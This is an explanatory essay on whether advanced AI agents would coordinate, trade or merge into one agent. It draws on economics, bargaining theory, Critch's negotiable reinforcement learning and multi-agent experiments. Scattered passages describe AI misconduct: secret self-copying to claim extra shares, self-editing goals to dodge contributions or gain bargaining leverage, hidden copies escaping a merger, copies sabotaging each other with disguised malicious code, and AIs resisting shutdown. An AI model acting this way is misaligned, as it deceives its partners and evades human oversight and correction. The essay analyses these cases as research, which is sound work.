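This system works only if the group can count fishers. Suppose ten AIs share a resource equally and one of them secretly becomes ten identical AIs, each with its own licence. There are now nineteen licence holders, and the copies together get 53 percent of the resource instead of 10 percent. The group could make each original AI share one licence with its copies, but it would need a reliable way to trace where every AI came from.

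It also depends on being able to see what others do. A boat in the wrong place is easy to spot, but a program can run inside a computer that outsiders cannot inspect, and a colony can break the rules light-years away. The stakes matter too, because an AI that cheats once might gain enough power to ignore its neighbours from then on, while a fisher who cheats gains a good day's catch and has to face the same neighbours the next morning.

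Alanya is therefore good evidence that coordination does not always need a ruler, but weaker evidence that advanced agents could coordinate without one. It is most relevant to agents that share a region, have known owners and compete for something they can easily measure, such as sunlight.

### Paying for what everyone values

Even agents at peace could miss out on most of what they could achieve together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as the same amount of flourishing civilisation, and other people's simulations hardly at all.

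Without an agreement, everyone builds simulations of themselves. If everyone agrees to switch, each person trades one galaxy of simulations for a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves everyone 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

The gain depends on the number of people. A thousand people with these preferences would only break even, and a hundred would lose 90 percent of what they had. If two people with different values each adjust their own galaxy to suit the other as well, each can at best roughly double what they get. Large numbers of separate agents therefore have much more to gain from coordination than two do, as long as they share some values.

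They also have a strong incentive not to contribute, because each person would do best if everyone else switched and they kept their own simulations. One possible solution is a contract that takes effect only if at least 90 percent of people sign. Forethought calculated that if 100 million people valued a shared good 0.001 percent as much as their own projects, each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900, yet the contract would have only a 0.001 percent chance of taking effect. People would refuse because their own signature is very unlikely to decide the outcome. Requiring everyone to sign would make each signature decisive, but then a single refusal would prevent the contract from taking effect.

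An advanced AI that expected such a contract could avoid paying in a new way, by editing itself to stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask it for money. If enough AIs did this, nobody would pay for the good, and many AIs would no longer want it.

Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping one government, or a fairly small number, with the power to tax. The case for this depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does, and coordination would not make them give more. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a dictator might spend more on shared goods, because only one person's private wants would have to be met first. People might also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

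Taxation is also hard to combine with strong defences. If nobody could conquer any of the million galaxies, their owners could ignore the competitive pressures that worry Assadi, but they could also refuse to pay the tax.

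## Why might agents merge instead of trading?

Agents that cannot enforce one another's promises could merge into one agent, which would remove the need for promises. Companies that want to work together face a similar choice between trading and combining, which economists have studied for almost a century.

### Why companies grow and then stop

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase used the costs of buying from outsiders, including the cost of enforcing contracts, to explain why companies exist. A company avoids these costs by employing people to do the job, but then it has to supervise them, which gets harder as it grows. Coase argued that a company stops growing when bringing one more activity in-house would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

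Suppose a company pays 11 in trading costs for each activity it buys from outsiders. Supervising its first in-house activity costs 2, the second 4, the third 6 and so on. The company does five activities itself, because supervising a sixth would cost 12. If AI cut supervision costs to a tenth, the company would grow to about 55 activities. But if AI also cut trading costs to a tenth, the company would go back to five. Cheaper coordination therefore leads to larger agents only if supervision costs fall by a larger proportion than trading costs.

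The economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's theory from the 1970s onwards. He argued that trade is especially risky when one side has to invest in something that only the other side can use. Suppose a factory costs 60 to build and fills a single order, which is worth 100 to the only possible customer and costs 20 to produce. A price of 90 would benefit both. But once the factory exists, the supplier is better off accepting any price above 20 than closing it, so the customer can insist on paying 30. A supplier that expects this will not build the factory without a very reliable contract. If one company owned both businesses, neither could threaten the other.

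Williamson also asked why one giant company doesn't do everything. Such a company could let its divisions run like separate companies and step in only where that helped, so it should do at least as well as separate companies would. He answered that bosses cannot credibly promise to step in only when it helps, and that managers work less hard when they no longer keep the profits. Both problems exist because the people involved want different things.

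### Two AIs build a third

AIs might be able to avoid those problems. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) imagined two AIs building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and physical assets.

If two AIs trade instead of merging, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. They will also miss some opportunities because each knows things it won't reveal. Suppose an AI values one of its programs at 40, and a buyer would pay either 50 or 100 for it, with equal probability. Asking for 50 gains the seller 10, while asking for 100 gains it 60 half the time, or 30 on average. So the seller asks for 100, and half the time they miss a sale that could have benefited both. The seller can't rely on asking the buyer what the program is worth, because a buyer willing to pay 100 would say 50. If the two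 AIs merged, they would be parts of one agent and would have no reason to lie to each other.

Dai argued that the two AIs only have to check their successor once, while they are building it, whereas a merged company has to supervise its employees forever. He thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If trading uses up 2 units of the pair's resources a year, and building and checking a successor uses 100, the merger will have saved as much as it used after 50 years. That isn't long for software that could last for millions of years. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

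The single check has to be very good, because a programmer can hide a trick in code that experts read, as Assadi's example of the inspection software shows. The successor's goals could also drift as it learns, and then somebody would again have to keep checking it.

Handing assets over to the successor is also risky, because if one parent gives up everything first, the other can keep its own. They could limit this risk by taking turns handing over a hundredth of their assets, so that neither is ever more than one installment ahead. But a parent might also hide some hardware and a copy of itself, which inspecting the successor would not reveal.

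### Rewriting goals and combining networks

Agents could also merge without building a successor, if each rewrote its own goals to match a common set. They wouldn't have to transfer any assets, but each would have to prove that its goals had changed, a kind of proof Dai considers harder. He suggested that a trusted third party could verify and enforce the agreement, though the process might stop before all the agents had merged into a singleton, because the last two blocs would have no third party left to trust. Those two could still try to build a joint successor, since both could watch every step of its construction.

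Agents with the same goals might still disagree about which plan would achieve them, so Dai proposed that they combine their beliefs as well. Agreeing on the common goals is a separate problem.

Engineers already merge AI models in a more literal way, by combining the numbers, called weights, that determine how a neural network behaves. In the simplest method, two models start as copies of the same base model and receive different training. If the base weights are *w*₀ and the trained weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the merged model has weights

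*w*₀ + *k*[(*w*₁ − *w*₀) + (*w*₂ − *w*₀)],

where *k* sets how strongly to apply the changes. This takes far less computation than training a new model.

Merging models can combine their skills surprisingly well. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025), used an automated search to mix a Japanese language model with two models trained for mathematics in English. One merged model solved 52 percent of a set of maths problems in Japanese, while none of the originals solved more than 30 percent. But results vary a great deal. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025), compared six methods and found that only the simple method described above reliably improved performance.

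These methods mostly need models built from the same base model. Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then produce a network that can't do it. For example, a network with two units can return any number it receives if the first unit passes on positive numbers and the second passes on negative ones. A second network has the same units in the opposite order. The first network's input weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. In the second network, both pairs are −1 and 1. Every average is 0, so the merged network always returns 0. Researchers can sometimes fix this by matching up the units before averaging, but AIs with different numbers of units or layers have no simple correspondence between their weights.

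Combining skills is also easier than combining goals in agreed proportions. Hammoud and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging a model trained to refuse dangerous requests with one that lacked this training could produce an unsafe model. Two AIs bargaining over a merger would want to know in advance which of their goals would survive, and current methods can't guarantee this. Designing a successor together looks more promising for agents that care about the outcome.

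### What if every worker is a copy?

Dai later pointed out that AIs could avoid many coordination costs without merging any goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019), he considered a company whose workers are all AIs that want what its chief executive wants. There would be no office politics, and no worker would hide information to protect a career. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also noted that rivals would have no discontented employees to bribe or poach.

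Such a company could take advantage of economies of scale that human companies have to give up. One of Dai's examples is a merger between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes engines at a cost of 20 each, another puts them into boats at no further cost, and customers buy 100 − *P* boats at a price of *P*. If each company maximises its own profit, the first charges 60 per engine and the second charges 80 per boat. They sell 20 boats and earn a combined profit of 1,200. A merged company would charge 60 per boat, sell 40 and earn 1,600. Customers and owners both gain, because the boat division no longer pays a marked-up price for engines.

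Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AI should not run the entire economy. He thought some countries would realise this, nationalise everything and put it under a single AI. They could then outcompete countries that refused.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument about companies compelling but doubted that countries would be forced to do the same, because inefficient countries usually survive, while inefficient companies go bankrupt. Dai replied that such countries would fall behind and have little influence on how the rest of the universe is used. That would follow only if unclaimed resources go to the strongest, and a country with good defences might not care about losing that influence. Economies of scale also wouldn't put one country ahead if many adopted the same system at about the same time.

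Shah also pointed out that workers with identical goals still have to share information. In his experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the plan was too large and complicated to understand. Dai answered with Hanson's idea that divisions could operate like separate companies while a chief executive looks for rare chances to help them work together. This is the same arrangement that led to Williamson's puzzle, and copies with shared goals would avoid both problems he identified. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also said that agents with perfectly matched values might still coordinate badly.

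Dai recalled Shulman's work on organisations of uploaded human minds and concluded that uploads would gain less from sharing identical values than other AIs would. An organisation of uploads could give every job to copies of one person, but other people would do some of the jobs better. Another kind of AI might be able to specialise in each job and keep the same values.

### Could AIs really merge their goals?

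Hanson had hoped that future robots would respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to keep peace among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) argues that AIs that can merge will not need laws to keep the peace. Dai also worried that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would make safer AIs less competitive.

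A commenter objected that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, since an AI's goals might be spread throughout a neural network in a way nobody could write down as a formula. Dai replied that a formula isn't necessary. Two AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If an AI's goals are too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate, he expected it to lose to AIs that are nearly as intelligent and have goals that are easy to separate.

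This second reply assumes that such AIs exist and that they gain more from merging than they lose by being slightly less intelligent. If separable goals make an AI 1 percent less productive and merging saves 5 percent of output, the goals are worth having. But if they make it 10 percent less productive, selection works against them. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Dai has also suggested that AIs with simple goals would find merging easiest, which he considers bad news because human values are complicated.

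The same commenter thought AIs might be worse than people at keeping agreements. A program can break a promise and copy itself to another country, while a person has only one body and can't easily hide from the police. AIs could also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people do, which would make them harder to predict. Dai answered that a merger replaces promises. Once a successor owns everything and wants the agreed outcome, its parents have no resources left to break the agreement with. This stops a parent that changes its mind later, but not one that hid resources beforehand.

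Another commenter compared building a joint successor to raising a child. Dai replied that parents usually keep their wealth for as long as they can, whereas merging AIs would hand over control as soon as possible. He took this as a sign that people do not have children mainly to coordinate. One objection was that noble families often arranged marriages to coordinate and avoid damaging conflicts.

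The ability to merge may also develop slowly, as AIs gradually get better at coordinating. If so, power should concentrate gradually, and people might notice in time to limit it. But each small merger could look beneficial to those involved, as the sale of cheaper boats does.

### The trend towards larger societies

History offers some evidence that agents combine when coordination becomes easier. People once lived in bands of a few dozen, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nations. Bostrom extrapolates from this trend when he predicts a singleton. In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright argued that new technologies such as writing and money keep giving people new ways to benefit from cooperation, and that societies organised on a larger scale tend to outcompete the rest.

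Assadi objects that no state has ever ruled the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, held about a quarter of the world's land at its peak and then broke up. The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because colonies became independent. But some forms of cooperation have grown over the same period. The members of the European Union, for example, share a market and a body of law that none could leave without some loss. The trend towards larger-scale cooperation is therefore stronger than the trend towards a single ruler.

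An empire can use taxes from conquered land to pay for soldiers who conquer more. Millidge argues that empires still stop growing because the ruler has to rely on generals, who might want the throne, and officials, who might keep the taxes. Suppose each layer of officials keeps 20 percent of the taxes it receives. About 33 percent would reach the capital through five layers, and only 11 percent through ten. If the officials were copies of the ruler and each layer lost only 1 percent, 90 percent would still reach the capital through ten layers.

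But disloyalty was only one of the limits on empires. Armies also needed food, mountains and seas slowed them down, and neighbours formed alliances against them. Copies would solve the loyalty problem but not remove these obstacles. In space, message delays would also limit how closely distant copies could work together.

### Do copies of AI models work well together?

Today's AI systems offer a partial test, since developers often run copies of one model as a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They gave both the same total budget of steps and tested nine models on six kinds of task. The table shows how many extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) each kind of team used on average, and how its success rate on two of the tasks compared with a single agent's.

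| How the team worked | Extra tokens | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents worked separately and pooled their answers | 58% | +57% | −70% |
| Agents discussed the task as equals | 263% | +75% | −42% |
| One agent directed the others | 285% | +81% | −50% |
| One agent directed, and the others also talked directly | 515% | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Making an item in the game Minecraft is harder to divide, because it takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stones and made the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the supplies, but only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, and they usually did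 worse when a single agent could already succeed more than about 45 percent of the time.

Larger teams need more communication. If every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so 8 agents have 28 and 32 agents have 496. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of up to 32 agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams, so a team of 32 must have used more than four times as many tokens as a team of eight to do the same job. If one of them coordinates the rest, 32 agents need only 31 links, but work then has to wait for the coordinator.

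An experiment with copies of the same model supports Shah's point that shared goals don remove the difficulty of sharing information. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four copies chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one of them knew showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups of the other models tested did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time.

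Copies of one model can also have different goals. Anthropic told three copies to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They soon started sabotaging each other's work, and some disguised malicious programs as another copy's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled, but 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A ruler that wants loyal deputies therefore has to give them its goals as well as its abilities.

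Large teams have done well in other experiments. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share discoveries while they solved unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved up to four times as many puzzles as the same number of agents working separately, and its advantage grew with its size. Separate agents could do better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure.

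*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. An earlier team of dozens, directed by a human, took 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. The new team had a better model and 47 results from the earlier proof, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of team size. The proof does show that a thousand copies can work together on one difficult project. Some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done, and better ways to record progress solved this.

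Proofs are unusually well suited to teamwork because a computer can check each piece separately. On other kinds of work, Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) reports that groups of agents can fail even when each one acts sensibly. Anthropic looked at five problems familiar from human groups, including overuse of shared resources and free riding, four of which it had seen in its own systems. Its researchers are optimistic that rules and incentives borrowed from human institutions can fix some of these problems.

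None of these experiments compares a merged agent with separate agents that trade, which is the choice Dai described. Traders also have to exchange information and have reasons to lie. Heavy communication requirements are therefore an argument against merging only if a merged agent has to communicate more than traders do. It might not, since it could let its parts work separately and use prices to guide them. Dai recalls that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and calls this a warning about relying on theory.

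Merging has another drawback that Dai's comparison leaves out: copies tend to make the same mistakes. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared programming project, 18 independently gave their part the same name. This tendency does little harm when agents are choosing names, but it could be disastrous if they all make a serious error. If ten agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of adopting a fatally flawed design, the chance that all ten do so is one in 10 billion. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 10 percent.

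## What would a merged agent want, and would both sides accept it?

Before two AIs hand their assets to a joint successor, they have to agree on what it will want. Dai originally proposed that it maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. Suppose one AI wants forests, the other wants factories, and their successor has three possible plans for a continent.

| Plan | Forest AI's score | Factory AI's score | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% weight on forests |
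|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forest | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Half and half | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All factories | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A merged agent that gives both goals equal weight divides the continent, but one that puts 80 percent of the weight on forests plants trees everywhere. The factory AI would probably refuse to merge on those terms.

### Why add up utilities?

The main argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was trying to work out how a society should weigh its members' interests. As Zuber (2015) states it, Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 has two assumptions. Every individual, and whoever decides on their behalf, maximises expected utility when choosing between gambles with known odds. And whenever all the individuals prefer one gamble to another, so does the decider. The decider's utility function must then have the form given by Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining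 Notions (2/2)*:

*U* = *b* + *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + …

Each *a* is a weight of zero or more, and *b* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Suppose the successor instead scores each outcome by the utility of whichever parent does worse, which might seem fairer than a weighted sum. One plan gives both parents 4 for certain, and another is a coin toss that gives one parent 10 and the other nothing. Each parent expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the successor scores either result of the toss at 0, so it chooses the plan worth 4. A forum post about building one AI to serve everybody, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues more generally that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone it serves.

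The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even "equal weights" has no fixed meaning, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If the forest AI multiplied all its scores by ten, it would make the same choices, but a successor with equal weights would now plant forest everywhere. Treutlein, an AI researcher, points out that the parties must first agree on how to make their scales comparable, for example by giving each the same range from worst outcome to best.

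The known odds matter too. In Harsanyi's setting everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, and real agents often don't.

### Paperclips or staples

Soon after proposing mergers, Dai described two cases in which AIs would turn down a successor of this kind (*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, 2008). In one, an AI scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the reachable universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

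Suppose a successor with all their resources would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the paperclip goal, if it tried, and an 80 percent chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.45 and staples 0.40, so it makes only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and refuses to merge. Changing the weights can only change which goal the successor pursues. It makes only paperclips if they get more than about 47 percent of the weight, and only staples if they get less. At the exact threshold it is indifferent, and the slightest change in the odds would make it favor one goal.

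The two AIs could instead toss a coin and build a successor that pursues whichever goal wins the toss. The paperclip AI then has a 45 percent chance of reaching its goal and the staple AI has a 40 percent chance. If each would have only a 30 percent chance in a war, both should accept the coin toss.

A successor that maximises expected utility would never choose the coin toss. With its equal weights, the toss is worth 0.425, the average of 0.45 and 0.40, which is less than the 0.45 it can get by making paperclips. An average can never exceed the larger of the two numbers. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory.

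Such an agent could be easy to exploit. Suppose it likes fairness so much that it will pay a small fee to toss a coin instead of choosing either goal outright. It pays, and the coin lands on staples. It must now choose between certain staples and another toss, so it pays again, and could go on until it had nothing left. It can avoid this by deciding in advance to toss once and keep to the result, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). More simply, the parents could toss the coin before the successor has any goals. The successor can then be an ordinary utility maximiser, although the parents together have done something no ordinary utility maximiser would prefer to do.

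Whichever parent loses the coin toss will want to back out. Both parents would therefore have to hand their assets to a machine before they see the result, and the machine would adopt the winner's goal when the coin lands.

How often agents need a lottery depends on how much they value extra resources. The table covers the case where two AIs divide a fixed stock of resources and whoever gets enough is certain to succeed.

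| How each AI values its share | Even split is worth | Coin toss for everything is worth | What a successor with equal weights does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share | 0.71 | 0.5 | Splits evenly |
| In proportion to the share | 0.5 | 0.5 | Any division, since all score the same |
| Nothing below 60%, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Gives one side everything it needs |

Fixed weights work well in the top row, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before. In the middle row, a successor would make only one product if it took slightly fewer resources to make than the other. The parents might still agree to this if neither knew beforehand which product that would be, because each would have a chance of getting the product it wanted, as with a coin flip.

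### A lock with two likely combinations

In Dai's other case, two AIs disagree about a fact. They find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Tomorrow they can try to open the safe, but each attempt costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility. The contents are worth 3 units to each of them.

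If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is better than 2, so both try. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each guess a 45 percent chance, expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying either one, and keeps the money. Each parent thinks the successor would pass up a very good opportunity, so neither agrees to merge.

The successor's caution would save money. At most one of the guesses is right, so the parents will together spend two dollars to open a safe whose contents are worth a dollar fifty to either one. They are certain to lose as a pair, and they go ahead only because each expects the other to bear the loss. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argued in 2004 that agreement should count for less when it rests on contradictory beliefs, as when two people both want a duel because each expects to win. They required the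 decider to respect unanimous preferences only where such disagreements play no part. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) builds on their condition to study deciders that only roughly satisfy assumptions like Harsanyi's. It finds that such a decider, like Dai's cautious successor, must have goals and beliefs that are roughly weighted averages of the individuals'.

This may be a good way to design a government. But the parents use their own beliefs to decide whether to merge, and by those beliefs the cautious successor is a bad deal.

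If each AI reached its guess by examining good evidence, the other's confidence should make it doubt that guess. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents cannot go on disagreeing if they know each other's conclusions and start with the same priors, meaning their assumptions about how likely things are before they see any evidence. After talking, both AIs might give each guess about a 45 percent chance, and then neither would choose to try, even on its own. Dai's example therefore needs AIs with different priors. Nobody knows how common such lasting disagreements would be among advanced agents, though AIs with very different designs might have many.

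### Giving weight to whoever predicts better

Averaging beliefs is not the only way to merge agents that disagree. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what a jointly owned machine would have to do to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Each party judges the machine's policy by its own beliefs. Critch proved that at every step the machine has to choose the action that maximises

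*w*₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[*U*₂].

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. P₁(observations) is the probability, under party 1's original beliefs, of everything the machine has seen so far, given what it has done. E₁[*U*₁] is the utility party 1 would now expect from the action if the machine follows the same rule at every later step. Because this expectation depends on later steps, the designer solves the final step first and works backwards.

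So the machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, never an average of the two, and it shifts weight towards whichever party made better predictions. If both have the same beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and don't affect the choice, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. The robot starts by giving their interests equal weight. If it sees red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's, because she thought red was nine times as likely as he did. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the whole cake.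 If the robot sees green, Bob gets the whole cake for the same reason. Before they see the cake, each of them expects 27 from this arrangement, compared with 20 from an even split.

The robot is settling a bet that Alice and Bob would both have wanted to make. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that no robot with fixed weights could give both of them 27. But if Alice and Bob were only 60 percent sure, a robot that saw red would value giving Alice the whole cake at 18 and an even split at 20, so it would split the cake. With these utilities, they would want to bet only if they were more than two-thirds sure.

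Critch's rule also leads the successor to try both parents' guesses at the safe. It has seen nothing yet, so each parent's interests have a weight of one half. If it spends the first parent's dollar on the first parent's guess and keeps any contents for that parent, it adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35 to the total. The cautious successor got the same figure, but compared it with the full 2 units that a dollar could buy. Here the dollar would otherwise have benefited only the first parent, so the successor gives up only 0.5 × 2 = 1 by spending it. The same reasoning applies to the second parent's guess, so neither parent now has a reason to refuse the merger because of the safe.

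The parents have also made a much larger bet. Suppose the first parent's guess opens the safe, and the second had given it only a 5 percent chance. The weights then move from equal to 18 to 1 in the first parent's favor, and the new weights apply to everything the successor does from then on. If both parents value resources in proportion to the amount, the first may end up with all the resources.

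Even small differences in forecasting could have this effect over time. If one parent gives a 60 percent chance to each event that happens and the other gives 55 percent, the better forecaster's weight grows by about 9 percent relative to the other's with each event. If the weights started equal, after 100 events the better forecaster's would be about 6,000 times as large, and the merged agent would serve that side almost exclusively. Both sides would have accepted this arrangement because each expected its own weight to grow. A parent that knew it was the worse forecaster would do better to adopt its partner's beliefs before merging, so that the weights would not change.

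Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs exactly and don't want to change their minds, an assumption they call critical. They also note that the parties must keep honouring the contract after the machine has settled the bets. Bob, for example, may regret the deal when he sees that the cake is red.

Critch's proof shows that the merged agent acts exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is unsure how a hidden coin landed at the start. If the coin landed one way, the world works as party 1 believes and only party 1's utility counts. If it landed the other way, the same is true of party 2. Evidence for party 1's beliefs therefore makes the agent more confident that party 1's goals are the right ones. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, describes a simple agent built this way,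 which settled bets in a small test environment. Critch suggests that people who feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world may be doing something similar.

### Bargaining over the weights

Critch's rule does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, because any change would be worse for the party it serves. Critch points out that two nations would be unlikely to agree to build such a machine.

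The best-known way to pick a single deal is due to the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the parties get from the deal and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get if talks fail. He showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no mutual gain unused, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. Its choice doesn't change if someone rescales a utility function, which deals with the problem Treutlein raised. Nor does it change if the parties lose options that they would not have chosen anyway.

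If the lottery between paperclips and staples picks paperclips with probability *p*, the paperclip AI succeeds with probability 0.9*p* and the staple AI with probability 0.8(1 − *p*). If talks fail, the AIs fight, and each has a 30 percent chance of reaching its goal. With these numbers, Nash's product is largest when *p* is about 48 percent. The table shows how the result changes if the AIs make threats or lie.

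| Situation | Chances if talks fail (paperclips, staples) | Lottery picks paperclips | Chances after the deal (paperclips, staples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 30%, 30% | 48% | 43%, 42% |
| Paperclip AI threatens a more destructive war | 25%, 5% | 61% | 55%, 31% |
| Both make such threats | 0%, 0% | 50% | 45%, 40% |
| Staple AI falsely claims 40% | 30%, 40% | 42% | 38%, 47% |

The paperclip AI improves its result by 12 percentage points, without having to fight, by threatening a war that would slightly reduce its own chances and nearly eliminate its rival's. If the staple AI makes a similar threat, the terms return almost to where they began, but any breakdown in the talks would now ruin both goals.

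Nash extended his bargaining theory to threats in 1953, assuming that the parties can bind themselves to carry them out. That assumption is often doubtful for people, because carrying out a threat usually hurts whoever made it. AIs that can prove what their code will do might be able to bind themselves much more easily. The ability that makes a merger trustworthy could therefore also make threats credible. Agents with little to lose from destruction would benefit most, like the reckless player who won the whole prize in Dai's button game.

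Agents could commit themselves to ignoring threats, but they would have to recognise them first. An AI that says it plans to build its own factories if talks fail is only describing its alternative, while one that builds a doomsday weapon purely to get better terms is making a threat. A reasonable test is whether the AI would have done the same thing with nobody to bargain with. Many cases would be hard to judge, since a weapon can also be for defence.

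The last row of the table shows that the staple AI gains 5 points by overstating its chances in a war, so it has a reason to lie. If both AIs claimed 45 percent, no lottery could satisfy them both, and they would fight even though a deal was available, as states sometimes do. Critch lists such exaggeration among the problems his method leaves open, along with the risk that parties will misreport what they believe or want.

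AIs that inspect each other's code might catch a lie about goals, but they would not catch an AI that had really changed its goals. Before the talks, an AI could edit itself so that it no longer minded losing a war. The inspection would show that its new goals were real, and it would get better terms because of them. To prevent this, the parties might have to base the deal on what each wanted at some earlier date, and they would need reliable records of that.

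Some private information can help both sides. Critch suggests that a party might give up part of its weight in exchange for facts the other party knows, because a better-informed machine could serve it well enough to make up for the lost influence.

### Must a coalition behave like one agent?

All these proposals produce a successor with a single objective. A group of agents might be able to work together without a single objective, and it isn't obvious that such a group would be at a disadvantage.

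A group can fail to have consistent preferences. Suppose three AIs vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common design for learning systems in which an actor chooses the action that a critic rates most highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims to maximise reward, but together they behave as though they do. The paper treats a group as one agent when describing it that way successfully predicts its behaviour. It excludes trivial descriptions, such as an agent that is equally happy with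 every outcome, because any behaviour would fit them. It also uses this method to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a single agent.

A group without a single objective can still be hard to exploit. *Why Not Subagents?* restates an earlier argument that a market of utility-maximising traders cannot be exploited, even though the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function. The market's final state depends on its starting state, because each trader can refuse any trade that would leave it worse off.

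The essay then argues that the members of such a group would gain by giving up some of their vetoes. Suppose a committee of two AIs acts only when both agree, and tomorrow it will face one of two proposals, with equal probability. One would give the first AI 10 units of utility and take 2 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. Whichever proposal came up, the AI that stood to lose would veto it. If they sign a contract today to accept either proposal, each gains 4 units on average. The committee now acts as if it were maximising the sum of their utilities. With enough contracts of this kind, the group would resemble the merged agent that Harsanyi's theorem describes.

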